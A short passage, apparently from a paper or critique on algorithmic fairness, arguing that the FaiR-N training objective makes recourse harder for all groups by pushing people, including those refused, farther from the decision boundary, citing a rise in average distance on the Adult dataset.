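FaiR-N can also make recourse harder for both groups at once. Its last term trains the network to keep everyone far from the boundary, including the people it refuses, and distance is meant to measure the effort they need to reverse the decision. Sharma and Paydarfar describe the added distance as protection against attacks. On the Adult data, the average distance rose from 2.16 to 2.52 by the network's own measure.
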